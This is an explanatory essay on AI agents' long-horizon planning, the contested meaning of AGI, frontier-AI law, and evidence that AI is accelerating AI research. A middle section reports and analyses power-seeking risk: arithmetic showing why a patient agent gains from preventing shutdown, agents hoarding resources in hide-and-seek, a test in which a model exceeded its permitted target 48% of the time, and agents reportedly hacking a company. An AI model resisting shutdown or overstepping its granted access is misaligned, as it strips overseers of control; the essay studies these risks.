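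Reasoning step by step does not guarantee that an agent can plan. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) gave language-model agents complete information about their situation, the result of each action and how good that result would be. On two sets of questions, agents that chose the best-looking next step still lost accuracy quickly as the answers required more steps. Keeping several promising sequences open at once did not solve the problem, because the agent still scored each one step by step. Agents that looked ahead to later consequences lost accuracy more slowly. Since the agents had all the information they needed, the problem was how they chose their actions.

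### Why long plans fail

Even a good plan can fail because small errors accumulate. If every step must succeed, and each does so independently with probability p, a plan of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. A 100-step plan succeeds about 37% of the time when each step is 99% reliable, and about 90% of the time when each is 99.9% reliable. At 99% reliability per step, a 1,000-step plan succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts.

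If that were the whole story, no person could finish a long project either, since people make mistakes far more often than once in a thousand actions. They succeed because they notice most of their mistakes and fix them. Suppose an agent makes an error on 1% of steps, but a check catches some of the errors and the agent then repairs them:

| Share of errors caught and repaired | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps |
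|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.004% |
| 50% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% |

Catching nine out of ten errors has the same effect as making a tenth as many. It may be much easier, because seeing that something is wrong is often simpler than getting it right the first time.

Frequent checking also matters. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time. If it tests a 100-step project only at the end and starts again whenever it fails, it needs about 273 steps on average. If it divides the project into ten equal parts and tests each before moving on, redoing any part that fails, it needs about 111. These figures assume perfect tests and independent parts, and real projects often break both assumptions. A model that checks its own work may miss the same error twice. Some errors can't be undone, such as an email sent to the wrong client. Others lie in the plan itself,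 so every part can pass its test even though the finished product is not what anybody wanted.

### How present agents keep going for days

Current agents combine several methods, most of which are ways to improve the result of this arithmetic. The basic one is the harness's loop, which shows the agent the result of each action. This exposes many errors, because the agent can see that a program crashed or a page failed to load and try something else.

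A long record eventually exceeds what a model can take in at once, so agents also write notes. According to Techno-Science's *GPT-6 Astra can now act directly on a computer*, when Astra works in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, it keeps notes that carry over when one record fills up and another begins. They might cover a requirement, a test result or why an earlier attempt failed. Notes on failed attempts are particularly useful, since an agent without them may repeat the same mistake for hours.

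Agents also hand work to subagents, which are separate copies of the model or different models. Each subagent gets one piece of the job and a fresh record, and returns only its result, which keeps the main agent's record short. After heavy early use, Latent.Space (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra* that Astra could direct and evaluate subagents and stay coherent over billions of tokens (words or parts of words) in a single thread of work. This is a tester's impression, not a controlled result.

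Dividing work among several agents does not always help. Shortly before Astra's release, The Decoder's *OpenAI is reportedly building Astra* described errors that build up over long workflows as a major weakness of agents. It also reported that teams of agents can do worse than a single agent on closely connected tasks such as planning, because the effort of coordinating cancels the gains. If each part of a design depends on all the others, there may be no good way to divide it.

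Engineering work can be easier to divide. Latent.Space used more than 20 billion Astra tokens on practical tasks and found that it could choose and train models, label data, read logs, and deploy and debug whole systems.

Much of this work suits agents because they can check it easily. If a system fails to start, the agent knows at once that something is wrong, although a system that starts may still have faults. Running a company gives much slower feedback, and a bad decision may look fine for a year.

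### Why long-term planning could be dangerous

Carlsmith, following earlier work by Nick Bostrom and Stephen Omohundro, lists things that help with almost any goal: continued existence, protection of one's goals from change, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Each gives an agent more options, which makes it more likely to have a good one. This leads to the claim Carlsmith calls instrumental convergence, that a capable, strategically aware planner with a faulty objective will by default have reasons to seek power as a means of achieving that objective.

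A simple version of this behaviour appeared when OpenAI trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with blocks and ramps. The hiders got a reward only for staying out of sight, but they learned to take control of the blocks to shut the seekers out, and then to lock away the ramps that the seekers were using to get in. The environment was very simple, and nobody was trying to discourage the behaviour.

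Patient agents, which discount future reward only slightly, have more to gain from avoiding interruption. Suppose an agent earns one unit of reward per step and people might switch it off with a 1% chance at each step, which is equivalent to multiplying its discount factor by 0.99. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent's expected total reward falls from 10 to about 9.2, so it would gain very little by preventing the shutdown. With a factor of 0.999, the expected total falls from 1,000 to about 91, so preventing the shutdown would increase it roughly elevenfold. Developers could change this incentive by rewarding agents for accepting shutdown, if they could ensure that the agents learned exactly that.

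The danger is greater if these agents can also replace human labour. An ambitious person needs soldiers, staff and suppliers, who can refuse, and Gubrud noted in 1997 that people's refusals help to limit war. A system that could do most paid work would need much less of this cooperation. Carlsmith makes the related point that a power-seeking system would be better placed in an economy whose infrastructure already ran without people. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, warn that leading companies are trying to build agents that plan and act on their own across almost everything people can do.

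Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe by this route before 2070 at about 5%, and raised his estimate to more than 10% in 2022. In September 2026, researchers at Anthropic gave double-digit odds that rogue superintelligent AI could destroy humanity, according to Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026). These estimates are personal judgements, and nobody has a method for checking them.

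### Objections and replies

People plan and understand power, yet most do not spend their lives pursuing it. Carlsmith argues that this reflects their circumstances more than their nature. Starting a billion-dollar company isn't worth the effort for most people, but nearly everyone would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. Rivals of similar ability, fear of the law and moral limits also restrain people. A machine far more capable than its overseers might have none of these restraints, so the comparison with people is only mildly reassuring.

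Developers could instead give agents objectives that end soon. In Cohen's proposed "Boxed Myopic AI", the agent works with a person in a sealed room, and only the reward from the current session counts, which ends before the door opens. The agent may understand how its advice will affect the world outside, but those effects cannot change its reward, so it has no reason to plan for them. This is the clearest answer to the problem, and Cohen believes that people could build it. Its commercial drawback is that work in a sealed room is slow, and people want agents to run factories and political campaigns, whose results take years. Carlsmith adds that a very capable system might do great harm even within a short period.

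A related proposal, which the engineer Eric Drexler developed at length, is to automate work with many specialised services instead of a general agent. One system translates, another designs parts, and people decide how to use the results. Specialised tools are often better at their own jobs, and a system that excels at cancer research but has no skill in hacking or politics is much less threatening. But combining the services can produce the kind of agent the proposal was meant to avoid. In Carlsmith's example, one system proposes plans for a company, another predicts their effect on earnings, another judges whether they are legal and a fourth hands out the tasks. Together they pursue long-term earnings, though no single system does. Keeping people at the handoffs between systems would preserve a check, as long as firms could resist the pressure to remove them as the slowest part of the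 process.

Current agents seem to support the sceptics in one respect, since they usually do the task they are given and then stop. Carlsmith's definition allows for this, because an agent can plan towards a goal during a task without having a goal that continues between tasks. Such an agent has little reason to gather power for later.

An agent with a limited task can still exceed its instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards that OpenAI adds to its products, did so 48% of the time. This shows that limiting a task does not by itself limit behaviour, because going outside the boundary can be the easiest way to finish. The model was probably not seeking power.

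GPT-6 Astra never exceeded the limit in the same test, so developers can apparently train away much of this behaviour, as Carlsmith's critics would expect. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the test after an earlier incident, and a model may behave differently in situations the designers did not anticipate. Cohen's argument about testing also becomes stronger as models get better at recognising tests. The weakest part of the risk argument is its assumption that a system plans consistently towards an objective, which Carlsmith lists among the steps most likely to mislead. If agents turn out to act mostly from habit and plan only when a task calls for it, instrumental convergence would predict their behaviour poorly.

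### Ranking systems by the length of the task

In 2023 the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed a scale that links general definitions of AGI to the length of tasks. A "t-AGI" is a system that beats most human experts on most mental tasks when the experts have time t for each task. The system may use any amount of computation.

| Time t | Examples of what the system must do better than experts |
|---|---|
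| 1 second | Recognise objects, answer trivia questions |
| 1 minute | Answer questions about a short text, look up facts |
| 1 hour | Write short articles, diagnose patients |
| 1 day | Negotiate business deals, run scientific experiments |
| 1 month | Found a start-up, write an operating system |
| 1 year | Nearly everything |

Ngo thought the systems of early 2023 were one-second AGIs, nearly one-minute AGIs, and a couple of years away from being one-hour AGIs. To describe superintelligence, he also specified how many people the system must outperform, typically all eight billion working together for a year. The scale replaces the yes-or-no question of whether a system is an AGI with a number, and shows why a system could be far better than people at quick answers but still fail at long projects.

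It differs from a planning horizon, because a system could win at a month-long task through fast, careful work with little foresight. Ngo still expected coherence over time to be the main difficulty. Training on long tasks is expensive and slow, and the longer an agent works, the less its situation resembles those in its training. In 2023 Ngo guessed that it would take six or seven years for systems to stay coherent over several days. Latent.Space's report on Astra suggests that agents may be ahead of that guess in engineering, though engineering covers far less than most mental tasks.

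Tasks that take people the same amount of time can also differ greatly in difficulty for a machine. Summarising a 10,000-page book and inventing a new kind of laser sensor might each take a person a month. The summary can be done chapter by chapter, but the inventor spends the month developing ideas that nobody has written down. Ngo argued that most projects longer than a year can be divided into shorter ones, but in mathematics finding the right division is often the hardest part. A system's t therefore depends on which tasks the tester includes, just as whether a system is AGI under OpenAI's Charter depends on which work counts.

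## The view that the term should be dropped or replaced

A system's result on Ngo's scale depends on which tasks the tester includes, and every definition so far leaves a similar choice open. Some researchers think better wording won't fix this and that people should stop treating AGI as a goal or milestone. A few deny that general intelligence exists even in people. Others think the term harms research, or that nobody could tell when AGI had arrived.

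### Whether people are general

LeCun called the concept of general intelligence "complete BS" on a podcast in late 2025, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He argued that people feel general, but that this is an illusion. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, uses chess as an example. Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best player in history, is good at chess only by human standards, because he would lose to programs that are not particularly hard to write.

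Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, which Legg and Hutter tried to measure. He considers the brain general because it could learn anything a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time or memory. Suppose someone has to learn a rule that sorts ten-by-ten grids of black and white squares into two groups. There are 2^100 (about 10^30) such grids. Most of the possible rules have no pattern, so the only way to learn one is to memorise the answer for every grid, and no brain could hold that much.

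But nobody needs such a rule, because most problems people care about have patterns. Hassabis points out that people, whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering, went on to invent chess and the Boeing 747. LeCun is right that human ability is not universal, but many definitions of AGI require only human breadth. Goldfeder and colleagues call these definitions inconsistent, because they think something limited to human abilities should not be called general. That is mostly an objection to the name. They reply that the name matters because researchers who think people are general may aim only to imitate them.

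Mitchell (2024), in *Science*, doubts that intelligence is a single quantity that engineers can keep increasing. Mitchell writes that most cognitive scientists see it as a mixture of general and specialised abilities that suit a particular way of life, and that much of it depends on having a body and learning from other people. Mitchell therefore doubts that a machine would reach human level and then quickly surpass it by rewriting its own software, since people can't easily re-engineer their brains either. The first point fits the uneven abilities of current systems well. The comparison with brains is less convincing, because AI systems can already help to build their successors. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), themselves sceptics, wrote in *AGI is not a milestone* that AI already automated a significant part of AI research.

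### What the word does to research

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, describe six "traps" that they think talk of AGI makes worse:

- Researchers share a word and wrongly assume that they share an aim.
- Vague goals are hard to test, so almost any good result can count as progress.
- Definitions that look technical hide judgements about which abilities are worth having, a point that *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) had also made.
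- Money, fashion or luck can decide which goals a field adopts. Researchers neglected neural networks for decades for reasons that turned out to be poor.
- "General" has at least eight meanings in machine learning, and a promise of generality lets developers postpone deciding what a tool is for.
- The cost of computing, and a habit of discounting outside expertise, keep most researchers and most affected people from having a say.

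Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend many specific goals instead of one, chosen by a wider range of people. They consider the objection that a better definition of AGI would be enough, and concede that Morris and colleagues avoid some of the traps. But they argue that people often want AGI as a goal because it offers a single grand vision, which conflicts with having many goals. They also expect the words "intelligence" and "generality" to attract hype however carefully anyone defines them.

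Huang's announcement showed that the hype is real, but it is less clear how much would improve without the term. Researchers chased benchmark scores and ignored outsiders before companies talked much about AGI, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues do not compare research with and without the term. If the field must have a unifying goal, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings, which is vaguer than AGI.

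### Why AGI may not be a milestone

Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which obviously worked and quickly affected the war and world politics. They don't expect AGI to be obvious or its effects to be sudden, partly because they think industries will take decades to adopt AI.

They sort definitions by what each one examines. Definitions based on impact, such as the one in OpenAI's Charter, describe the world more than the system. Whether an AI can outperform medical researchers, for example, depends partly on whether people let it run large experiments on patients. Definitions based on inner workings, such as whether a system really understands causes, are hard to check. Definitions based on test results encourage developers to build systems that pass the tests without being useful. When OpenAI released its model o3 in 2025, some prominent commentators called it AGI and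 others saw only marginal improvement. This disagreement is good evidence against the idea that people will know AGI when they see it.

Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability, which belongs to the system, from power, which depends on what people allow the system to do. They conclude that no critical level of capability will make human control infeasible. This is the weakest part of their argument, because a system that is good enough at hacking can take access that nobody gave it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked another technology company, Hugging Face, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

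### Whether "how close" has a meaning

Asking how far AI has come towards AGI assumes a scale with equal steps, like Celsius, where a rise from 10 to 20 degrees is the same size as a rise from 20 to 30. No measure of general AI ability is known to have equal steps. A model that scores 60% on a test does not necessarily have twice the ability of one that scores 30%, because the extra questions it got right may be much harder or only slightly harder.

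METR's time horizon looks more promising because its units are equal in length, but how close a model appears to AGI depends on whether progress is counted in minutes or doublings. METR put the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and that of its successor, Opus 4.6, at 719. If AGI required a time horizon of one working month, about 10,000 minutes, Opus 4.6 would be 7% of the way there in minutes, but 79% in doublings since GPT-2, a 2019 model with a time horizon of about two seconds. Counting minutes also implies that the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was a bigger advance than all earlier progress in AI, which is hard to believe. Counting doublings avoids this, but the data don't show that each doubling represents the same gain in ability.

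Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one index, which has a similar problem. The index assumes that scores follow this curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. If a is 1, a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%, a model one unit better scores 73%, and a model two units better scores 88%. The size of a unit therefore depends on the shape of the curve, and a different curve might fit the results about as well. Researchers also design new benchmarks to separate the latest models. If newer benchmarks do this more sharply, steady progress can look like acceleration, and the formula corrects for that only if every benchmark follows the same kind of curve.

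This is a serious problem for anyone who says that AI is 80% of the way to AGI, but less serious for forecasters, who can name a test and a pass mark and predict when AI will reach that mark. The choice of scale still affects the prediction. If the time horizon kept growing by as many minutes as it did between the two Opus models, it would reach 10,000 minutes after about 22 more intervals of the same length. If it kept growing by the same factor, it would take about three. Two results are far too few to show which forecast is more accurate, but later results can. Questions about wages or sales avoid much of the difficulty because wages and sales already have units.

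### Who writes the definition and who checks it

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, by J. E. Aguilera Briones, does not ask which definition is true. It asks which ones could settle a public dispute about whether AGI has arrived, and rates them on five criteria:

| Basis of the definition | Testable | Requires breadth | Clear about autonomy | Clear standard of comparison | Stable over time |
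|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beating people at many tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Paid work (OpenAI's Charter) | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Levels (Morris and colleagues) | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Mental abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Learning efficiency (Chollet) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

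Aguilera Briones then tests the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many mental tasks. The claim can pass only under the first definition, the weakest in the table. It can't be judged under the Charter's definition without evidence that AI is replacing workers, and the other three definitions do not support it. The phrase "well-educated adult" makes the claim sound as demanding as the definition from Hendrycks and colleagues, which requires matching such an adult in all ten abilities.

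One person chose the definitions and assigned every score, and Aguilera Briones accepts that independent raters might disagree. The evidence is from 2024 and 2025. The verdict based on Chollet's definition relied on ARC-AGI-2 scores from 2025, and the best 2026 entries scored far higher.

The more useful part of the paper is a separate audit of who wrote a definition, who benefits from the result of applying it, who certifies that a system meets it, whether outsiders can check or appeal that decision, and who may change the definition. The answers can matter a great deal to countries that adopt other people's definitions. Aguilera Briones notes that 19 Latin American countries account for about 6.6% of world output but receive about 1.1% of global investment in AI, and usually have little influence over the thresholds they adopt. He proposes that definitions be open to challenge and revision,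 which would be just as necessary if another term replaced AGI.

### What the replacements measure

| Term | What it measures | A hard case |
|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI | Whether AI changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did | Recognising the change in its early years |
| Powerful AI | Expert ability in most fields, plus the tools, speed and number of copies to use it | A system that has everything except reliable judgement |
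| Fully automated AI researcher | Whether AI can do all the work of improving AI | People still choose the projects |
| Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence | How fast a system learns to beat people at their own tasks and to do other useful ones | Deciding what counts as useful |
| Dangerous-capability thresholds | One ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon | How much help is too much |

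The term "transformative AI" is defined by the technology's effects, so it suits people who care about those effects and not about what a machine is like inside. But they may recognise transformative AI only afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the Industrial Revolution was extraordinary because growth lasted for decades, though it averaged less than 3% a year.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, used the term "powerful AI" in the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* to avoid AGI's associations. The term means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of fast copies. Narayanan and Kapoor object that this definition mixes what a system can do with what people let it do, such as ordering materials and directing experiments. Including both may suit forecasting, since both affect the outcome, but it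 makes it harder to test in a laboratory whether a system meets the definition.

A fully automated AI researcher matters because it could speed up the development of its successors. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this possibility deserves early warning systems, and say that AGI could arrive long before or long after such a researcher. Full automation is important because, by the bottleneck formula, a system that did 95% of the work could speed up the research at most twentyfold.

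Goldfeder and colleagues propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence because they expect specialised systems to outperform general ones. For example, they expect a program built to fold proteins to do it better than one that also folds laundry. But their definition requires more than most definitions of AGI, because a system must be able to learn to outperform people at anything people can do. They do not define "useful".

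Thresholds for single abilities are the most practical replacement for the term, because testers can look for one dangerous skill without deciding whether a system is general. OpenAI and Anthropic already use them to decide what safeguards a model needs. The companies write the thresholds themselves and judge whether their own models have crossed them, although Anthropic says it hopes to have independent reviews. The thresholds can also miss a danger that nobody thought to list.

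### The case for keeping the term

A goal can guide research without an exact endpoint. "Curing cancer" is also vague, but it helps researchers raise money and choose projects. The term AGI helped to revive interest in AI systems with broad abilities. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues could fairly reply that cancer researchers make progress through many specific goals.

Vagueness would matter less if a system that met one definition soon met the others, because a government could then prepare for all of them at once. That has not happened so far, since Agüera y Arcas and Norvig declared AGI in 2023 and others still deny it. Small differences in wording can also produce very different forecasts. In a survey of AI researchers that Aguilera Briones cites, the median date was 2047 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2116 for full automation of labour. Those forecasts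 are old, but the 69-year gap between such similar questions is a reason not to assume that the definitions will be met together.

Critics of the term also tend to keep much of the idea, so dropping the word would not remove the need to discuss the systems it describes. LeCun prefers "Advanced Machine Intelligence", but expects machines to eventually surpass people in every domain where people are intelligent. A comment on *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI safety* points out that this would meet most people's definition of AGI. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* makes the same point about a future that Narayanan describes, in which chief executives could hand most big decisions to AI.

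### Thresholds in law

Lawmakers have mostly avoided the term. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates "general-purpose" models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. It presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Regulators can apply that threshold before anyone tests the model, but it doesn't measure ability, so a model trained with more efficient methods could fall below it and be as capable as one above it.

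California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on "frontier" models, meaning the most advanced ones, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In Congress, a June 2026 draft placed its main duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, ArcaMax reported. Its successor, the FRONTIER Act, sets requirements by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) instead describes the act's obligations as depending on what a system can do. A revenue threshold is easy to check, but it could miss a small company that builds a dangerous model.

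By December there were three serious bills on frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would have a new regulator set up evaluations and would let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would go further and require approval before releasing an advanced model. Under this approach, the important decision is what a model must do to fail an evaluation, and officials can make it without deciding whether the model is AGI.

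The proposal closest to a definition of AGI is a plan, announced in September by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, to permanently ban "artificial superintelligence". According to WLRN, their summary covers systems that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", as well as systems capable of dominating people. Under most definitions, a system that only matches people is already AGI. A court applying the ban would have to decide which people to compare a system with, and on which tasks.

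## The view that such systems are here or a few years away

Some people say that AGI already exists, while others say that AI will be able to do nearly all human work within a few years. These claims need different evidence, and a person can accept one and reject the other. For example, Agüera y Arcas dates AGI to the first large language models, which could not have done a person's job. A forecaster might expect machines to take over office work by 2028 and still deny that any present system is AGI.

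### Claims that AGI has arrived

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig based their 2023 claim on the breadth of language models, which could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that language is "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it gains a much wider range of abilities. This is not true of people, who can lose language through brain damage and still do mathematics or play chess. But a language model's reasoning is not cleanly separate from its handling of words, and it can use other programs for tasks it does poorly.

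Joscha Bach, another early advocate of AGI, objects that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet, because it would learn better than a person while reading far less. This is close to Chollet's view that intelligence is efficiency in learning. Agüera y Arcas can answer that a system with broad abilities is general however it acquired them, so he and Bach disagree more about the definition of AGI than about the models.

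In early 2026 Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in Nature that language models already have general intelligence. They used a common informal definition, under which a system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the mental tasks a person can.

The best-known claims were made in September 2026 without a definition of AGI. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, Brockman said he personally believed the company had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Huang's post three days later was a reply to Chase Lochmiller, who had called Abilene, Texas, "the birthplace of AGI" (The Next Web, 2026). Lochmiller's company, Crusoe, built OpenAI's data centre campus there. Huang had already said in March that AGI had been achieved, as Kahn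 reported in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI'* (2026), so by his account AGI arrived before Astra's release.

The AGI Society compared Astra with the tests that researchers had proposed over the years, from Turing's conversation test to the ten tasks of Marcus and Brundage. For Turing's test, and for the Lovelace test, which asks whether a machine can originate something that its design does not explain, it could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. It also found that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the other proposed dimensions of intelligence. Astra's score was nearly perfect on the hardest FrontierMath problems, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a command line. Walsh, one of the researchers who spoke to Information Age, doubted that there would ever be a single test for artificial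 general intelligence, because of the word "general".

Some observers think the sceptics ask too much. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* (2026) criticises Marcus for judging Huang's claim by the ten tasks, several of which look more like tests of superintelligence, rather than by a definition of AGI he had helped to write. The criticism is fair, but it does not show that Astra meets that earlier definition, which includes long-term memory. Astra is AGI if breadth is enough, but the public evidence does not yet settle whether it meets the stricter definitions.

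### The argument that full substitution is near

Full substitution means that machines could do essentially all paid work. People who expect it within a few years usually argue that AI has improved steadily on a wide range of tests and that the cost of using it for a given task keeps falling. They also argue that AI now speeds up the research that produces better AI, so progress should accelerate, and that nobody has identified an obstacle that would stop it. Each step of this argument depends on a premise that people can reasonably dispute.

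### Benchmark trends

Epoch AI's capabilities index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Models without this ability had improved by 6 points a year. Another Epoch AI analysis put the speed-up at about 90%, starting in April 2024. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found a smaller speed-up of 40% in its own measure at about the same time.

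The argument holds only if these gains reflect a general improvement that carries over to ordinary work, and one result counts against that. Epoch AI looked for the acceleration in four measures and found no sign of it in the one built from WeirdML, a set of programming problems. WeirdML gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that companies had not trained their models for such conditions. Progress may therefore be fastest where companies focus their training.

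Naam objects more broadly that data from inside OpenAI and Google show agents managing much shorter tasks in practice than the benchmark trends predict, and that the gap is widening. The forecasters Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had already accepted part of this in August, when they wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that forecasting from METR's time horizon had "huge weaknesses". They preferred to use revenue and how much AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. Those measures are closer to real work, though the speed-up figures come partly from the engineers' own reports.

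### Cost

The argument also needs agents to become cheaper than people for whole projects, not only for the easy parts.

One measure of this is METR's (2026) expenditure horizon, the budget at which agents and people do equally well on a problem. At present agents do better on small budgets and people do better on large ones. With $100 to spend on a research problem, an agent might be the best choice, but with $100,000 it might be better to hire a researcher, because extra spending on agents soon stops helping. Lower agent prices raise the horizon, but if spending beyond some amount hardly helps, even a large price cut may not make agents the better choice for big projects. METR notes that once agents can keep making good use of more money, there is no horizon, and that if this were true throughout AI research, the work would count as automated under many definitions.

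The median researcher at OpenAI used agents worth about $2,400 a day in October, up from $1,500 in September, at the prices outside customers pay, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Over 250 working days, the October figure would come to $600,000, far more than most workers earn. A supporter of the argument would answer that OpenAI uses more because the agents are worth the money. OpenAI asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up to keep the most advanced coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its computing power. The choice was hypothetical, but these are very large shares, and the staff know the tools well.

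### AI that speeds up AI research

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* that, by its own measurements, it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal, for March 2028, is an automated AI researcher that can make progress on deep learning and alignment under human supervision.

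Such an intern still needs a lot of help. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and that agents rarely did high-level planning. iXBT reports that researchers credited people with most of the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor, although some pretraining researchers had developed ideas with OpenAI's coding agent.

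The most detailed outside evidence concerns Anthropic. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks with the company's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They said they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Their best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up.

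Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch AI index have risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times. When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. METR offers two possible explanations for the difference. Earlier scores may have understated Anthropic's models, in which case part of the measured acceleration is not real, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

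OpenAI's own figures suggest a smaller speed-up than Anthropic's. iXBT reports that OpenAI's models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of the index, while Epoch AI estimates 14 points a year since late 2024. That is an increase of about 17%, compared with 90% for Anthropic, though the comparison is rough because the two estimates use different models and dates. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) observes that OpenAI's data were richer than the evidence METR could publish.

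Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material from METR's text, and removed most of what METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details would help other companies speed up too. He agreed that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". His reason for the redactions is plausible, but they leave outsiders to trust METR's judgement on the 80% figure, which METR itself calls substantially uncertain.

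In a document published in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

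The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) that staff who used Anthropic's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. This is compatible with a doubling of overall speed. If AI made 55% of the work behind a new model 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the whole would go about twice as fast.

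The pace could therefore stay near double for a long time, or rise very quickly if agents also take over the other 45%.

### Pretraining loss

In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published a different kind of evidence in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and its loss measures how badly it does so on text that it has not seen:

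loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Here N is the number of tokens in the test text, and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower loss means better predictions. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's own code, which corresponds to a typical probability of 37% for the correct token. GPT-4 reached about 0.91, or 40%. Pachocki writes that a model at about 0.76, or 47%, was the first to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

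*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), a METR analysis written with Tom Cunningham, fitted two straight lines to the figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when the loss reaches 0.70 or a little less. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

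The measure has weaknesses. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which contains Anthropic's own loss curve, points out that loss does not account for the second stage of training, in which models learn by reinforcement to solve problems and write code. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), notes that GPT-5.2's loss was barely lower than GPT-4's, although GPT-5.2 came almost three years later and was much more capable. He also mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the sudden bend in the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI accepts that its test text is small.

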